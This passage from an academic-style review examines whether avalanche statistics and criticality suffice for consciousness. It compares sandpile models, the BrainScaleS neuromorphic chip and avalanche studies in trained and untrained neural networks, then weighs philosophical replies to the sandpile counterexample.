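*Avalanche exponents and corrections to scaling for a stochastic sandpile* finds that avalanche distributions in Manna's model generally aren't pure power laws, because they include a factor that depends on the logarithm of the avalanche size. It also confirms that avalanches in which grains leave the grid obey finite-size scaling in Manna's model, and reports that they don't in the BTW model. Manna's model is the better choice if we want a sandpile with a spatial layout that passes scaling tests.

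The simplest example uses Manna's rule without a spatial layout, so each grain jumps to a random site anywhere in the system. Grains can no longer leave at an edge, so each jumping grain instead vanishes with a small probability ε. A toppling site releases two grains, and each survives with probability 1 − ε. If a fraction *p* of the sites have a grain, each survivor causes another toppling with probability *p*. The branching ratio is therefore σ = 2*p*(1 − ε).

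The pile adjusts *p* by itself. Each added grain causes *p*/(1 − σ) topplings on average, and each toppling loses 2ε grains on average. Gains and losses balance when the product of these two quantities is one, which happens at *p* = 1/2. Above that value the pile loses grains faster than it gains them, and below it the pile grows. At *p* = 1/2 the branching ratio is 1 − ε. If one grain in a thousand vanishes, σ is 0.999, and the avalanches that do start have a mean size of 1,000. The pile becomes exactly critical only as ε approaches zero, which also requires an ever larger number of sites.

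Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this kind of mean-field sandpile as mathematically equivalent to a critical branching process, with a size exponent of exactly 3/2. Its duration exponent is 2, so it matches both values from the cortical cultures. A defender of sufficiency therefore can't dismiss the random-neighbour sandpile for having the wrong exponents or irregular scaling, as they might dismiss the BTW model. The random-neighbour sandpile is also the simpler of the two.

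### A chip with 32 neurons

Sandpiles don't look much like brains, however closely their avalanche statistics match. In *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2019) studied something considerably closer to a brain, a prototype chip called BrainScaleS 2. It has 32 artificial neurons with 32 synapses leading into each, or 1,024 synapses in total.

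Each neuron is an electrical circuit whose voltage rises with incoming current and leaks away within a few milliseconds. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a pulse, resets and cannot fire again for about 5 milliseconds. Six of its synapses are inhibitory, so pulses arriving through them lower the voltage.

A processor on the chip changes the strength of every synapse according to a rule with three parts:

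- The synapse weakens when a pulse arrives shortly after the receiving neuron has fired, too late to have helped cause the firing.
- It loses a small fraction of its strength at each update.
- It receives a random change that is positive on average.

When the network is quiet, the positive changes dominate and synapses grow stronger. As activity rises, more pulses arrive too late, until the weakening offsets the strengthening and activity stabilises at about 20 pulses per second for each neuron. The rule uses only information available at the synapse, and no part of the chip measures how close the network is to a critical point.

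The experimenters controlled that distance through the strength of the input. They chose how many of each neuron's 32 synapses received random pulses from outside, and the rest connected the neurons to each other. If each pulse causes *m* further pulses on average and *h* pulses per time step come from outside, then the average activity *a* satisfies *a* = *ma* + *h*, so *m* = 1 − *h*/*a*. If outside pulses account for a fifth of the activity, *m* is about 0.8, and if they account for a fiftieth, about 0.98. Plasticity keeps *a* roughly constant, so when the input is weaker, the synapses between neurons must produce more of the activity, and the network moves closer to criticality.

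This is similar to the random-neighbour sandpile, where the small loss ε determined how close σ came to one. In both systems a slow process keeps an average in balance, and that balance determines the branching ratio.

For each level of input, Cramer and colleagues began with all synapses at zero and let plasticity run for 625 seconds of the model neurons' time. They then froze the synapses and recorded for 104 seconds. They did this 100 times with different random numbers, which was practical because the chip runs about a hundred times faster than their software simulation of the same network.

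### Avalanches on the chip

The researchers defined avalanches much as Beggs and Plenz had. An avalanche can contain more than 32 pulses because the same neuron may fire several times. When few synapses received outside input, avalanche sizes followed a power law over two orders of magnitude, with an exponent close to 1.5, as in a critical branching process. With stronger input, the power law ended at a smaller avalanche size and its exponent moved away from 1.5.

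Their curve comparison was much less informative, because they compared the power law only with an exponential, and the power law fit better at almost every level of input, even when the network was clearly subcritical. Klaus and colleagues had used a more demanding set of rival curves for neuronal recordings.

As the input weakened, the branching ratio approached one but stayed below it. The network's activity also remained correlated with its own past for longer, and the length of this memory matched the value predicted from the branching ratio with a correlation of 0.998. Both quantities come from correlations over time in the same recordings, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. The network's increased sensitivity is a better sign. Its response to six extra input pulses, adjusted for the number of input synapses, was largest when the outside input was weak.

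With only 32 neurons, the chip was too small to test whether the largest avalanches keep growing as the network grows. Cramer and colleagues therefore simulated idealised networks of different sizes with the same plasticity rule. The avalanche-size cutoff grew as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 ± 0.2, so doubling the number of neurons roughly tripled the cutoff. This is good evidence that the rule leads towards a critical state, but only indirect evidence about the chip, because the simulation left out the hardware's noise and irregularities.

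The paper's main text reports no avalanche durations and no shape collapse. Without durations, one can't check whether the exponents agree. The chip passes the weaker tests and, in simulation, a test of finite-size scaling, but the main text doesn't show that it passes the whole set.

### What the chip could compute

The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether criticality helps with computation. They fed the chip a random sequence of pulses and trained a linear classifier to read answers from the activity of 16 of its neurons. In one task, the classifier had to count the input pulses in the last *n* time steps. In the other, called parity, it had to determine whether that number was odd or even. Parity is harder for a linear classifier because each extra pulse reverses the answer.

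Criticality improved performance on difficult tasks and worsened it on easy ones. Networks counted over 5 steps best when they were well away from the critical point, and over 25 steps best when they were close to it. Parity benefited from criticality more than counting did. When the researchers switched a trained network between strong and weak input, it performed better with strong input on parity over 5 steps and better with weak input on parity over 15 steps.

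The likely reason is that networks near criticality retain information about their input for longer. A single neuron's activity still carried information about an input pulse after about 60 milliseconds near criticality, compared with 20 milliseconds far from criticality. Tasks that depend on much earlier input need this longer memory, but in easy tasks the old information interferes with the new.

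More abstract measures of information did increase near the critical point. Pairs of neurons shared more information, and each neuron's past predicted more about its future. The researchers also measured how well the past of two neurons together predicted the next activity of one of them. Some of this predictive information was redundant (available from either neuron's past), and some was synergistic (available only from both together). Both kinds increased towards criticality, and each was about ten times as large as the information that only one of the two neurons provided.

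These results make the chip a more serious example than a sandpile, because it has both avalanches and at least some of the sensitivity to its own earlier states that Algom and Shriki connect with consciousness. Its ability to count pulses over 25 time steps is little reason to think it is conscious. But an explanation of why it isn't conscious has to cite something other than pulses, inhibition, plasticity or useful memory, since the chip has all of these.

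### Counting avalanches in trained networks

Networks used in artificial intelligence are much larger and more capable than the chip, but the evidence of avalanches in them is weaker. Most of these networks work with continuous numbers instead of pulses, and their units are rarely silent. Researchers therefore have to define what counts as an avalanche, and their definitions differ widely.

Ren and Feng closely followed the neuroscientists' method. They trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text one word or word fragment at a time and carry a memory forward, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The networks had between 8 and 128 units in the layer that carries the memory, and most reached an accuracy of about 87 percent. Ren and Feng counted a unit as active when its value was more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its own average.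 They defined an avalanche as an unbroken run of steps that each had at least one active unit.

In networks with 8 units, avalanche sizes fell off exponentially early in training and followed a power law with a cutoff around when performance was best. The power law's exponent changed substantially with the threshold, whereas in a critical branching process it should stay at 3/2. Networks with 16 or more units did not produce a power law at either stage.

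The estimated branching ratio was also highest in the smallest networks, at close to 0.9. Ren and Feng call this near-critical, which seems generous because a ratio of 0.9 implies a mean avalanche of only ten activations.

Another problem with comparing small and large networks is that the same threshold doesn't define comparable avalanches in both. Suppose units fluctuate independently and follow a bell curve. With a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, each is inactive about 87 percent of the time. All 8 units of a small network would be inactive together at about 32 percent of steps, leaving plenty of gaps between avalanches. All 128 units of a large one would be inactive together about once in a hundred million steps, so an avalanche would hardly ever end. Real units are correlated, so gaps will be much more common than that, but the avalanches still aren't comparable. The branching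 ratios are more trustworthy, since Ren and Feng could estimate them without a threshold and got consistent results.

Ren and Feng don't think the small networks are critical in the ordinary sense either. They propose that each review produces its own branching process, with a branching ratio that varies from review to review but is always below one, so none of the processes is critical. The pooled avalanches still follow a power law somewhat steeper than 3/2. Input also arrives at every step, so these networks lack the slow driving of a sandpile.

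### Stricter tests, but before training

Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) ran a more complete set of avalanche tests in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*. They studied layered networks and treated each layer as a time step. An avalanche's duration was the number of layers over which the signal stayed stronger than it had been at the input. Its size was the total excess over the input level.

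These untrained networks had random connections and 3,000 layers, with 25 to 1,000 units per layer. The researchers collected about four million avalanches for each width. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations over more than two. Extrapolated to very wide networks, the exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration, close to the values for the crackling noise that magnets produce.

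The exponents also agreed well with each other. In the widest network, the size and duration exponents implied that mean avalanche size grows as duration to the power 1.59. A direct fit gave 1.53, and the best shape collapse gave 1.58 ± 0.11.

The power laws are partly a result of selection, because the researchers adjusted the strength of the random connections separately for each width and kept the value that gave the straightest lines on a logarithmic plot. The shape collapse is harder to explain this way, because they did not select for it.

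They also tested three versions of ResNet, a widely used design for image recognition, again without training. Avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws, but more weakly than in the random networks, and the largest avalanches did not fit the expected relation between size and duration.

Ghavasieh and colleagues found that networks learned best when they started near the critical region. But they don't generally expect networks to stay there after training, because a task introduces its own characteristic scales. Their results are therefore strong evidence that random artificial networks can pass avalanche tests, but hardly any evidence about trained ones. Untrained networks may be the better example for asking whether avalanche statistics are sufficient for consciousness, because they can't recognise a digit or complete a sentence, so people are less tempted to think of them as conscious.

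### Measures that replace avalanches

Much of the other work on trained networks uses different measures of criticality. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) applied two of these, a branching parameter and the Lyapunov exponent, to 80 trained image classifiers. The branching parameter describes whether activity grows or shrinks as it passes through the network. The Lyapunov exponent is positive if small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and negative if they shrink.

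All 80 networks were on the supercritical side. Those closer to the critical point tended to be more accurate, and over about a decade the field's networks moved closer to it. These results don't establish whether the networks' activity contains avalanches of all sizes.

In a later paper, *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) gave networks a rule loosely similar to the chip's plasticity. The rule strengthened some of a unit's incoming connections if the unit's response varied little from one image to another, and weakened them if it varied a lot. Networks that started far on either side of the critical point all converged on a branching parameter of one and a Lyapunov exponent of zero.

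The branching parameter is the less surprising of these results. It is the variation at the output divided by the variation at the input, and the rule pushes each unit towards the average variation of the input, so a ratio near one follows almost automatically. The convergence of the Lyapunov exponent is more informative because the rule doesn't target the exponent directly.

When the researchers trained these networks to recognise handwritten digits, ordinary training made the networks supercritical. The rule could prevent this, but it lowered accuracy. In their earlier paper, a different method, which penalised distance from criticality, had improved accuracy. The method used to keep a network critical seems to matter at least as much for performance as whether the network is critical.

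### Avalanches during training and in language models

Several studies from 2026 use "avalanche" to describe events in a network's gradients, the numbers that determine how each connection should change during training. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) applies a rule from a model of earthquakes to these numbers. Values above a threshold spread to other positions, which may then exceed the threshold too, and the size of the avalanche is the number of these updates. The researchers' probe therefore creates the cascade, and no comparable burst of activity takes place among the network's units.

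*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses gradient avalanches to study grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has learned its training examples. The largest avalanches grew with the size of the network, as expected near a critical point. But avalanche sizes covered less than 1.5 orders of magnitude at each network size, and power-law fits over such a short range are unreliable, according to the paper.

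*Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) follows similar cascades in language models during training. Its exponents describe how the largest cascade grows with model size, and the paper explicitly distinguishes them from the exponents of avalanche sizes and durations. Measuring its exponents therefore can't replace an avalanche test.

The self-published manuscript *avalanchellm token layer activation event cascades in llms under gain scaling* comes closest to studying neuronal avalanches in a trained language model. It marks strong activations as events on a grid, with the words or word fragments of a text along one side and the model's layers along the other, and looks for cascades among them. It treats its fits of heavy-tailed distributions as purely descriptive and does not claim that the model is equivalent to a brain. Even if its results are accepted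 as reported, they fall well short of showing that a language model is critical. Nobody appears to have published a full set of avalanche tests on the activity of a trained large language model, so these models currently add little to the objection.

### The systems side by side

The last column lists common tests that the studies above did not attempt or did not report.

| System | Units | Rule | Tests passed | Failed or doubtful | Not attempted or reported |
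|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTW sandpile in two dimensions | Grid sites | Topple at four grains, one to each neighbour | Branching ratio near one, growing cutoff | Simple finite-size scaling, agreement among exponents | Shape collapse |
| Manna sandpile | Grid sites | Topple at two grains, sent to random neighbours | Finite-size scaling | Pure power laws | Shape collapse |
| Random-neighbour sandpile | Sites without positions | Topple at two grains, sent anywhere | Mean-field exponents and a branching ratio near one, both by derivation | None | Shape collapse |
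| Chip of Cramer and colleagues | 32 spiking neurons | Fire at a threshold, with plastic synapses | Size exponent near 1.5, branching ratio approaching one, growing cutoff in software | Comparison with an exponential, which barely distinguished levels of input | Durations, agreement among exponents, shape collapse |
| LSTMs of Ren and Feng | 8 to 128 memory units | Trained to classify film reviews | Power law in size with 8 units only | Stable exponent, branching ratio near one, power law in larger networks | Agreement among exponents, shape collapse |
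| Random networks of Ghavasieh and colleagues | 25 to 1,000 units in each of 3,000 layers | Random connections, no training | Power laws, agreement among exponents, shape collapse | Power laws partly selected by tuning | Tests after training |
| Image classifiers of Vock and Meisel | Units of 80 different networks | Trained to classify photographs | None | Branching parameter and Lyapunov exponent, both supercritical | Avalanche sizes, durations and shapes |

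## The argument against sufficiency and replies that change the claim

Researchers who study criticality in brains already know the sandpile objection. In Brain Inspired's *BI 212 John Beggs* (2025), a podcast interview, the host mentions that Per Bak's sandpile is also critical and asks what is special about criticality in brains. Beggs replies that reviewers of papers and grant applications often raise this question. He answers that criticality is useful to brains because a network near the critical point transmits and stores information well and can respond to both very weak and very strong stimuli.

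This is a good reason for a brain to be near-critical, but it doesn't settle anything about consciousness, since a system might process information well without experiencing anything. Beggs thinks we don't know enough about what consciousness is, expects it to arise collectively from many interacting neurons, and concludes only that criticality may be relevant. Nobody seems to have published the sandpile objection as a full argument about consciousness, so the following version is a reconstruction.

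### The argument in four steps

1. If avalanche statistics are sufficient for consciousness, then every system that has them is conscious.
2. Some simple systems have them.
3. Those simple systems are not conscious.
4. Therefore, avalanche statistics are not sufficient for consciousness.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the three premises are. Premises 2 and 3 together describe an unconscious system with avalanche statistics, and premise 1 implies that no such system exists if the statistics are sufficient. Premise 1 is hard to dispute because it only states what "sufficient" means.

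But "avalanche statistics" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If the claim is that passing every avalanche test is sufficient for consciousness, the chip of Cramer and colleagues is not yet a counterexample, because it has passed only a power-law fit. The random networks of Ghavasieh and colleagues are a better one, because they passed stricter tests. If the claim is instead that criticality itself is sufficient, the best counterexample is a system that is critical by design, such as the random-neighbour sandpile in the limit of very rare losses.

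The conclusion is also narrow. Even if sandpiles are unconscious, criticality could still be necessary for consciousness or a good marker of it in human patients.

### Simulated and physical examples

*Emergent complexity* (2008) supports premise 2 by reporting that a large class of driven systems can evolve to a critical state. A defender of sufficiency could object that the sandpile is only a computer model, and the textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) calls its relation to real sand vague. When the program runs, the physical system is a processor switching currents on and off, and those currents need not form avalanches. Just as simulating a storm makes nothing wet, simulating a critical system may not make the processor critical.

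This would exclude the sandpile models and the networks of Ghavasieh and colleagues, but not physical systems. The neurons on Cramer's chip are real circuits, and a pulse from one changes the voltage of the next. The crackling of magnets is also physical. Beggs explains the branching ratio with the example of nuclear reactors, which engineers run at a ratio near one because the chain reaction dies out below that value and explodes above it. Nobody has put a reactor through the full set of avalanche tests as a candidate for consciousness, but it is hard to dismiss as a simulation because it is a physical branching process close to its critical point.

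### Judging that a sandpile is unconscious

Premise 3 is a judgement that no measurement supports. Doctors infer consciousness from what people say and do, or from indices calibrated on people who could report their experiences. Researchers could calculate a similar index for a sandpile model, which is a grid of numbers, by adding a grain, recording the topplings and measuring how hard the record is to compress, much as they do with a brain's response to a magnetic pulse. But the threshold that separates conscious people from unconscious ones has no known meaning for the model.

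Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) argue in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* that theories should address "paradigm cases", in which researchers can compare conscious and unconscious versions of the same process. In visual masking, for example, an experimenter flashes an image and then a second one that can hide it. People see the first image when the gap between them is long but not when it is short. At some gap in between, they see it about half the time, and even an unseen image can affect their responses. Researchers can then look for what differs between trials in which people see the image and trials in which they don't.

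Doerig and colleagues note that small networks offer no paradigm cases. Sandpiles offer none either, because they never report anything and nobody knows of one that is conscious in one state and unconscious in another.

A judgement can still be a good reason to reject a theory if we are more confident in the judgement than in the theory. Suppose Ana is certain that a particular sandpile has the right statistics and 95 percent confident that it is unconscious. If the statistics were sufficient, the sandpile would be conscious, so she can't consistently give sufficiency a probability above 5 percent. If she is only 90 percent sure that the sandpile has the statistics, the limit rises to 15 percent, because sufficiency could be true of an unconscious sandpile that lacks them. Further examples, such as the magnet and the reactor, can lower this limit but never raise it, because sufficiency requires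 every system with the statistics to be conscious.

It is less clear how confident Ana should be. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, judges that it probably doesn't feel like anything to be a stone. He also describes biases that make people too quick to attribute consciousness, such as a tendency to attribute emotions more readily to things with faces. The same tendency could make us too reluctant to attribute consciousness to things that have no face, voice or needs. Someone already convinced that avalanche statistics are sufficient will reject premise 3. The argument can't force them to change their mind, but it shows how many unlikely things they have to call conscious.

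### The small network argument

The most similar published argument is about other theories of consciousness. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) take properties that researchers have proposed as the key to consciousness and, for each one, describe a tiny network that has it.

| Proposed key to consciousness | Small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which activity feeds back to where it came from | Two neurons that excite each other |
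| A closed loop of perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as two neurons |
| Synchronized firing | Three interconnected neurons |
| Competition in which one neuron wins and its activity stabilizes | Seven neurons, of which three compete, three supply input and one controls vigilance |
| Complexity, as Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman defined it in 1998 | Nine neurons in three clusters |

The nine-neuron network is the most surprising of these, because complexity seems to require a large network. Tononi and Edelman looked for a cluster of neurons with strong internal connections, weak connections to the rest of the network and a rich repertoire of states. Herzog and colleagues imagine three such clusters of three neurons each. Each neuron's state is described by *p* bits, so it has 2^*p* possible states, which is more than a million when *p* is 20. The neurons in a cluster settle the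 first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and so on, so they finish in under 200 milliseconds however large *p* is.

Herzog and colleagues also consider what a theorist might add to exclude such networks. Requiring attention wouldn't exclude them, because attention takes only one extra input from a second small group of neurons. Requiring cognition doesn't help either, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people and presumably isn't conscious. A large number of neurons isn't enough. They describe a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, and see no obvious reason why it should be more capable of consciousness than a chain of three.

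They leave open the possibility that recurrence, attention and complexity are relevant. Each may be part of a minimal sufficient condition, a combination that is enough for consciousness but would not be enough if any part were missing. For example, a match lights if someone strikes it while it is dry and surrounded by oxygen. Dryness is an essential part of that combination, but it isn't enough to light the match on its own. Criticality could have a similar role in consciousness.

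The small network argument depends on the same kind of judgement as premise 3. Herzog and colleagues present it as a judgement when they describe their networks as ones to which "one would not like to assign consciousness".

Their method of shrinking the network doesn't work for criticality, though, because two neurons can be recurrent but can hardly produce avalanches of every size. Critical sandpiles are simple because every site follows the same short rule, but they may have thousands or millions of sites, so they have more in common with the chain of ten billion neurons than with the networks in the table. Cramer's chip, with 32 neurons, comes closest to a small network in the original sense.

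### Precise theories and vague theories

Doerig and colleagues turned the small network argument into one of four criteria for theories of consciousness and applied the criteria to 13 theories. ConCrit was not one of the 13, but we can apply the criteria to it.

It does fairly well on paradigm cases. The anaesthesia studies compare the same brains awake and unconscious, although they concern whether a person is conscious at all rather than why someone sees one image and misses another.

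The second criterion is the unfolding argument. A network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that gives practically the same output for every input, so the two would behave identically and give the same reports in any experiment. If a theory counts only one of them as conscious, Doerig and colleagues argue, no experiment could show that it is right. They aim this argument at theories that tie consciousness to how the parts of a system interact. Avalanche statistics also describe internal activity, so an unrestricted version of ConCrit seems to have the same problem. One could build a network that answers every question as a person would, but whose activity never spreads in avalanches of all sizes. Other researchers have disputed the unfolding argument, so this objection isn't decisive.

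The remaining two criteria work together. One is the small network argument, which has a counterpart for large networks. The other is the "other systems" argument, which requires a theory to specify which systems besides awake humans are conscious. Doerig and colleagues discuss a theory that attributes consciousness to loops between the thalamus and the cortex. It may be true that an adult who loses these loops becomes unconscious, but another creature might achieve consciousness with different anatomy. They compare this to Microsoft Word, which runs on several operating systems. A list of one computer's components explains neither what Word is nor where else it could run.

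Doerig and colleagues think these two criteria create a dilemma. If a theory identifies consciousness with a precise property, some simple system usually has that property. If the theory uses a vaguer property, such as human-like thought, simple systems no longer count as conscious, but the theory can't make clear predictions about anything other than humans.

If ConCrit defines consciousness by avalanches or by distance from a critical point, sandpiles and reactors count as conscious. They may not if it also requires the right material, but unless the theory specifies which materials are right, we can't use it to determine whether an insect or a chip is conscious.

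### Restricting the claim to biological systems

One reply is that ConCrit applies only to biological systems that researchers can independently assess for consciousness. For Algom and colleagues, this means assessment by behavioural and clinical criteria. They describe "systems capable of subjective experience" as a scope condition and do not define it formally. With this restriction, criticality is sufficient if every critical system within the domain is conscious. A sandpile is outside the domain, so premise 1 no longer applies to it.

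This is principled as a rule about testing. A theory of consciousness must start with cases in which we can tell whether someone is conscious, and the anaesthesia studies did so for reasons unrelated to sandpiles. The rule also avoids the unfolding argument, because no patient has had their cortex replaced by an equivalent without feedback.

But a claim can be true in cases where we can't test it. If no current test can establish whether a patient who cannot move or speak is conscious, she is outside ConCrit's domain. She would enter it once someone invented a reliable test, even though her brain hadn't changed. The domain's boundary therefore can't explain why criticality would be enough for consciousness inside it but not outside.

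Algom and colleagues also identify near-critical brain activity with conscious experience, which is a stronger claim than that the two vary together. Identities of this kind usually hold everywhere. If lightning is an electrical discharge, it is one on Jupiter too. So to exclude sandpiles, they need to identify experience with something that brains have and sandpiles lack.

They write that consciousness depends on the substrate (the material a system is made of) as well as on its dynamics, and they leave the necessary biological and structural conditions to future work. They also leave open whether artificial systems with critical dynamics could have even minimal forms of consciousness. This position is reasonable, but if the substrate matters too, then criticality alone is not sufficient, which is the conclusion of the original argument.

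The concession also fits poorly with their use of universality, which they compare to Spinoza's view that adequate knowledge rests on properties common to all things. Most details of a system's substrate make no difference to its behaviour near a critical point. If criticality matters for the mind because it is the same in every material, it is hard to see why the material should decide whether a critical system is conscious.

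### Independent reasons to restrict it

A restriction is easier to defend if there is a reason for it other than saving the theory. Seth offers one in his argument for biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems, though not necessarily all of them, are conscious. He developed it mainly in response to claims about conscious artificial intelligence, not to defend ConCrit against the sandpile objection.

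As part of his case, Seth attacks computational functionalism, the view that some kind of computation is sufficient for consciousness. In the standard theory of computation, which goes back to Alan Turing, a machine manipulates symbols by following a finite set of rules. Only the order of its steps matters, not how long they take. Seth suggests that brains may also depend on processes that don't fit this description, such as continuous electromagnetic fields, fine differences in timing and chemicals that diffuse freely between cells. Other biological functions, including metabolism, need particular materials.

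These doubts count against a simulated sandpile, but less clearly against Cramer's chip, whose voltages vary continuously in real time. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. To exclude the chip, the magnet and the reactor, a defender of ConCrit needs Seth's positive claim that consciousness requires life. Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon, so even that claim would not exclude every possible machine.

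Wiese (2024), in *Artificial consciousness*, restricts sufficiency in a similar way but is more specific about what is missing. Wiese assumes that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness in living organisms, while an artificial system may need the right computation "+ X". Wiese draws a candidate for X from the free energy principle, a mathematical description of systems that maintain a boundary with their environment and stay within a narrow range of states, as humans do when they keep their body temperature near 37 °C. Wiese argues that such systems share a certain kind of causal flow, which conventional computers lack even when they simulate the same computation.

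Wiese may be wrong about this, but at least the proposal gives us something to look for in a new machine. ConCrit could add a further condition of its own, but Algom and colleagues have not yet proposed one.

Adding an X also changes how much criticality explains. Doerig and colleagues warn that an extra ingredient may matter more than the mechanism it was meant to repair. Suppose the X that distinguishes a rat from a reactor is being alive. Criticality might then explain how a waking rat differs from the same rat under anaesthesia. That would be an important discovery, but about changes of state in a system that can already be conscious.

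### Living systems that pass the tests

Restricting the claim to living systems doesn't remove all the counterexamples. The slices of rat cortex that Beggs and Plenz grew in dishes were alive and made of neurons, and Wilting and Priesemann accept that such isolated networks reach the critical point. If the slices were unconscious, then criticality in living brain tissue is not sufficient for consciousness either. Algom and colleagues could exclude them because no behavioural or clinical test works on a slice, but that exclusion again depends on our methods. Seth could give a better reply, because he ties consciousness to our nature as living organisms and a slice of cortex is only part of an organism.

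Anaesthetized animals and people are whole organisms, and ConCrit makes explicit predictions about them. *Is there sufficient evidence for criticality in cortical systems?* (2020) responds to the Brazilian team whose data from anaesthetized rats satisfied the relation among the three exponents. It notes that the team found signs of criticality in systems as different as cultures, anaesthetized brains and awake brains, and argues that this variety casts doubt on any role for criticality in information processing. The variety is at least as much of a problem for the claim that the same signs are sufficient for consciousness.

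We can make the argument from human data instead of intuitions about sandpiles. In the study by Maschke and colleagues, a power law with a cutoff described avalanche sizes in all ten people under propofol or xenon, none of whom reported any experience afterwards. Premise 3 then rests on people's own reports. These are imperfect, because someone might have an experience and forget it, but they are much better evidence than we have for any sandpile.

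These recordings establish a weaker conclusion, that a power law in avalanche sizes is not sufficient for consciousness, even in humans. They don't refute the claim that criticality is sufficient, since other measures in the same study suggested that the unconscious brains had moved away from the critical point. The rats passed a stricter test, but they couldn't report whether they had experienced anything.

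### Accepting minimal experience

A defender can also keep the claim unrestricted and reject premise 3. According to Herzog and colleagues, some researchers, such as the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, respond to the small network argument by accepting that tiny networks have an extremely small amount of consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory accept something similar for certain very simple circuits.

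Algom and colleagues take a similar view, based on Spinoza. For Spinoza, every physical thing, not just a brain, has a mental side, which he called its "idea". Algom and colleagues define consciousness as any mental aspect of any bodily activity and treat it as a matter of degree. On this view, even a stone has an idea, but its mental life is extremely poor and lacks reflective awareness because its body is so simple. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether Spinoza held such a graded theory, or any theory of consciousness in the modern sense.

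Algom and colleagues also hold that all mental activity has some qualitative character and is available to the mind to some degree. Taken literally, this gives the stone a faint experience, even though its "idea" might sound like only a technical term. Yet they leave open whether artificial critical systems could be even minimally conscious, which is puzzling because a chip is as much a physical thing as a stone. Perhaps they mean something more by "minimal forms" than what a stone has.

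If everything has a mental aspect, premise 3 is false and the argument against sufficiency fails. But the claim that criticality is sufficient for consciousness then becomes trivial, because any other property, such as being blue, would also be sufficient. Criticality also couldn't be necessary, since a stone would have a mental aspect without being near a critical point. The strong version of ConCrit must therefore be about something narrower than consciousness as Algom and colleagues define it.

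Reflective awareness is an obvious candidate, but the original argument then applies to it too. If a critical sandpile lacks reflective awareness, criticality is not sufficient for it. If the sandpile has reflective awareness, its experience is no longer minimal, and the reply loses most of its appeal.

Algom and colleagues also draw on Spinoza's view that we have adequate ideas of properties that are equally present in the parts of a thing and in the whole. Scale-free activity has the same structure in its parts as in the whole, so they take it to be the physical side of ideas with an adequate structure. They apply this to brains, but their reasoning relies on a parallel that holds for every physical thing. A sandpile is a standard example of scale-free activity, so by the same reasoning its ideas should also have an adequate structure.

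### Degrees of consciousness

Criticality might instead determine how conscious a system is. But if only distance from the critical point counts, this can't be right as a comparison between different systems. A random-neighbour sandpile with very rare losses and a critical slice of cortex in a dish would both rank above the awake animals that Wilting and Priesemann studied.

Algom and colleagues can avoid this ranking because they also tie degrees of consciousness to the complexity of the body. But then complexity has to explain why an animal is more conscious than a sandpile. Criticality would then mark changes in degree within one system, and we couldn't use it to determine which systems are conscious.

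A graded view at least does not require a line between conscious and unconscious systems, which Doerig and colleagues think panpsychists can only draw arbitrarily. But it still needs a scale that applies to both animals and sandpiles, and without paradigm cases that scale is just as hard to test.

A theory that counts a few neurons as conscious also has to explain why a person seems to have a single consciousness. Herzog and colleagues imagine two separate networks of three neurons, each with its own faint experience, and ask what happens when someone connects them. The two experiences might merge, remain separate, or give way to several new ones based on different groups of neurons. Doerig and colleagues extend this to the human brain in their large network argument, which holds that if a few neurons can be conscious, a brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems.

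The problem is particularly serious for criticality, because critical systems look similar at different scales. Avalanches of many sizes occur within a quarter of a large sandpile as well as in the whole pile, and Beggs and Plenz found them in small slices of cortex. If being near-critical is enough for some experience, an awake cortex should contain a huge number of overlapping experiences, and we can't tell from closeness to criticality which of them is the person's.

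Algom and colleagues address a related puzzle that Spinoza scholars call the "pancreas problem". If every bodily process has a mental side, why is nobody aware of their pancreas? They answer that lower-order bodily activity is further from criticality, so the corresponding ideas are not well integrated into the mind as a whole. Researchers could test this by measuring how close different organs are to a critical point, though the paper presents no data. Even if this explains the pancreas, it doesn't apply to a small patch of cortex that is as close to criticality as the rest.

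## The reply that avalanche tests do not establish criticality

A defender of criticality can also dispute premise 2, that some simple systems have the relevant property. Some systems pass avalanche tests without being critical, so the defender can ask for better evidence that the simple systems are critical before accepting the premise.

Oren Shriki, who later developed ConCrit with Inbal Algom, helped to establish this. In *Can a time varying external drive give rise to apparent criticality*, Priesemann and Shriki (2018) found that neurons that never influence each other can, at least approximately, produce convincing avalanches.

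### Independent neurons with a shared input

Suppose the neurons in a population are unconnected and fire at random, but an outside input raises and lowers all their firing rates together. If λ is the average number of spikes per time bin in the whole population, a bin is silent with probability *x* = e^(−λ). An avalanche of *d* bins is a run of *d* active bins with a silent bin on each side, which has probability *x*²(1 − *x*)^*d*.

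At a constant rate, this doesn't look critical. With λ = 1, each additional bin multiplies an avalanche's probability by 0.63, so only about one avalanche in 60 lasts ten bins or more, and almost none last 100. With λ = 5, silent bins are so rare that about half of all avalanches last 100 bins or more.

If the input drifts slowly, so that λ spends equal time at every level, we can count avalanches of duration *d* by adding up *x*²(1 − *x*)^*d* over all values of λ. Since a small change in λ changes *x* in proportion to *x*, this becomes the integral of *x*(1 − *x*)^*d* from 0 to 1, which is 1/((*d* + 1)(*d* + 2)). Avalanches of 100 bins are therefore 78 times as rare as those of ten, and avalanches of 1,000 bins are 97 times as rare as those of 100. For long avalanches, this is a power law with exponent 2, the same as for a critical branching process.

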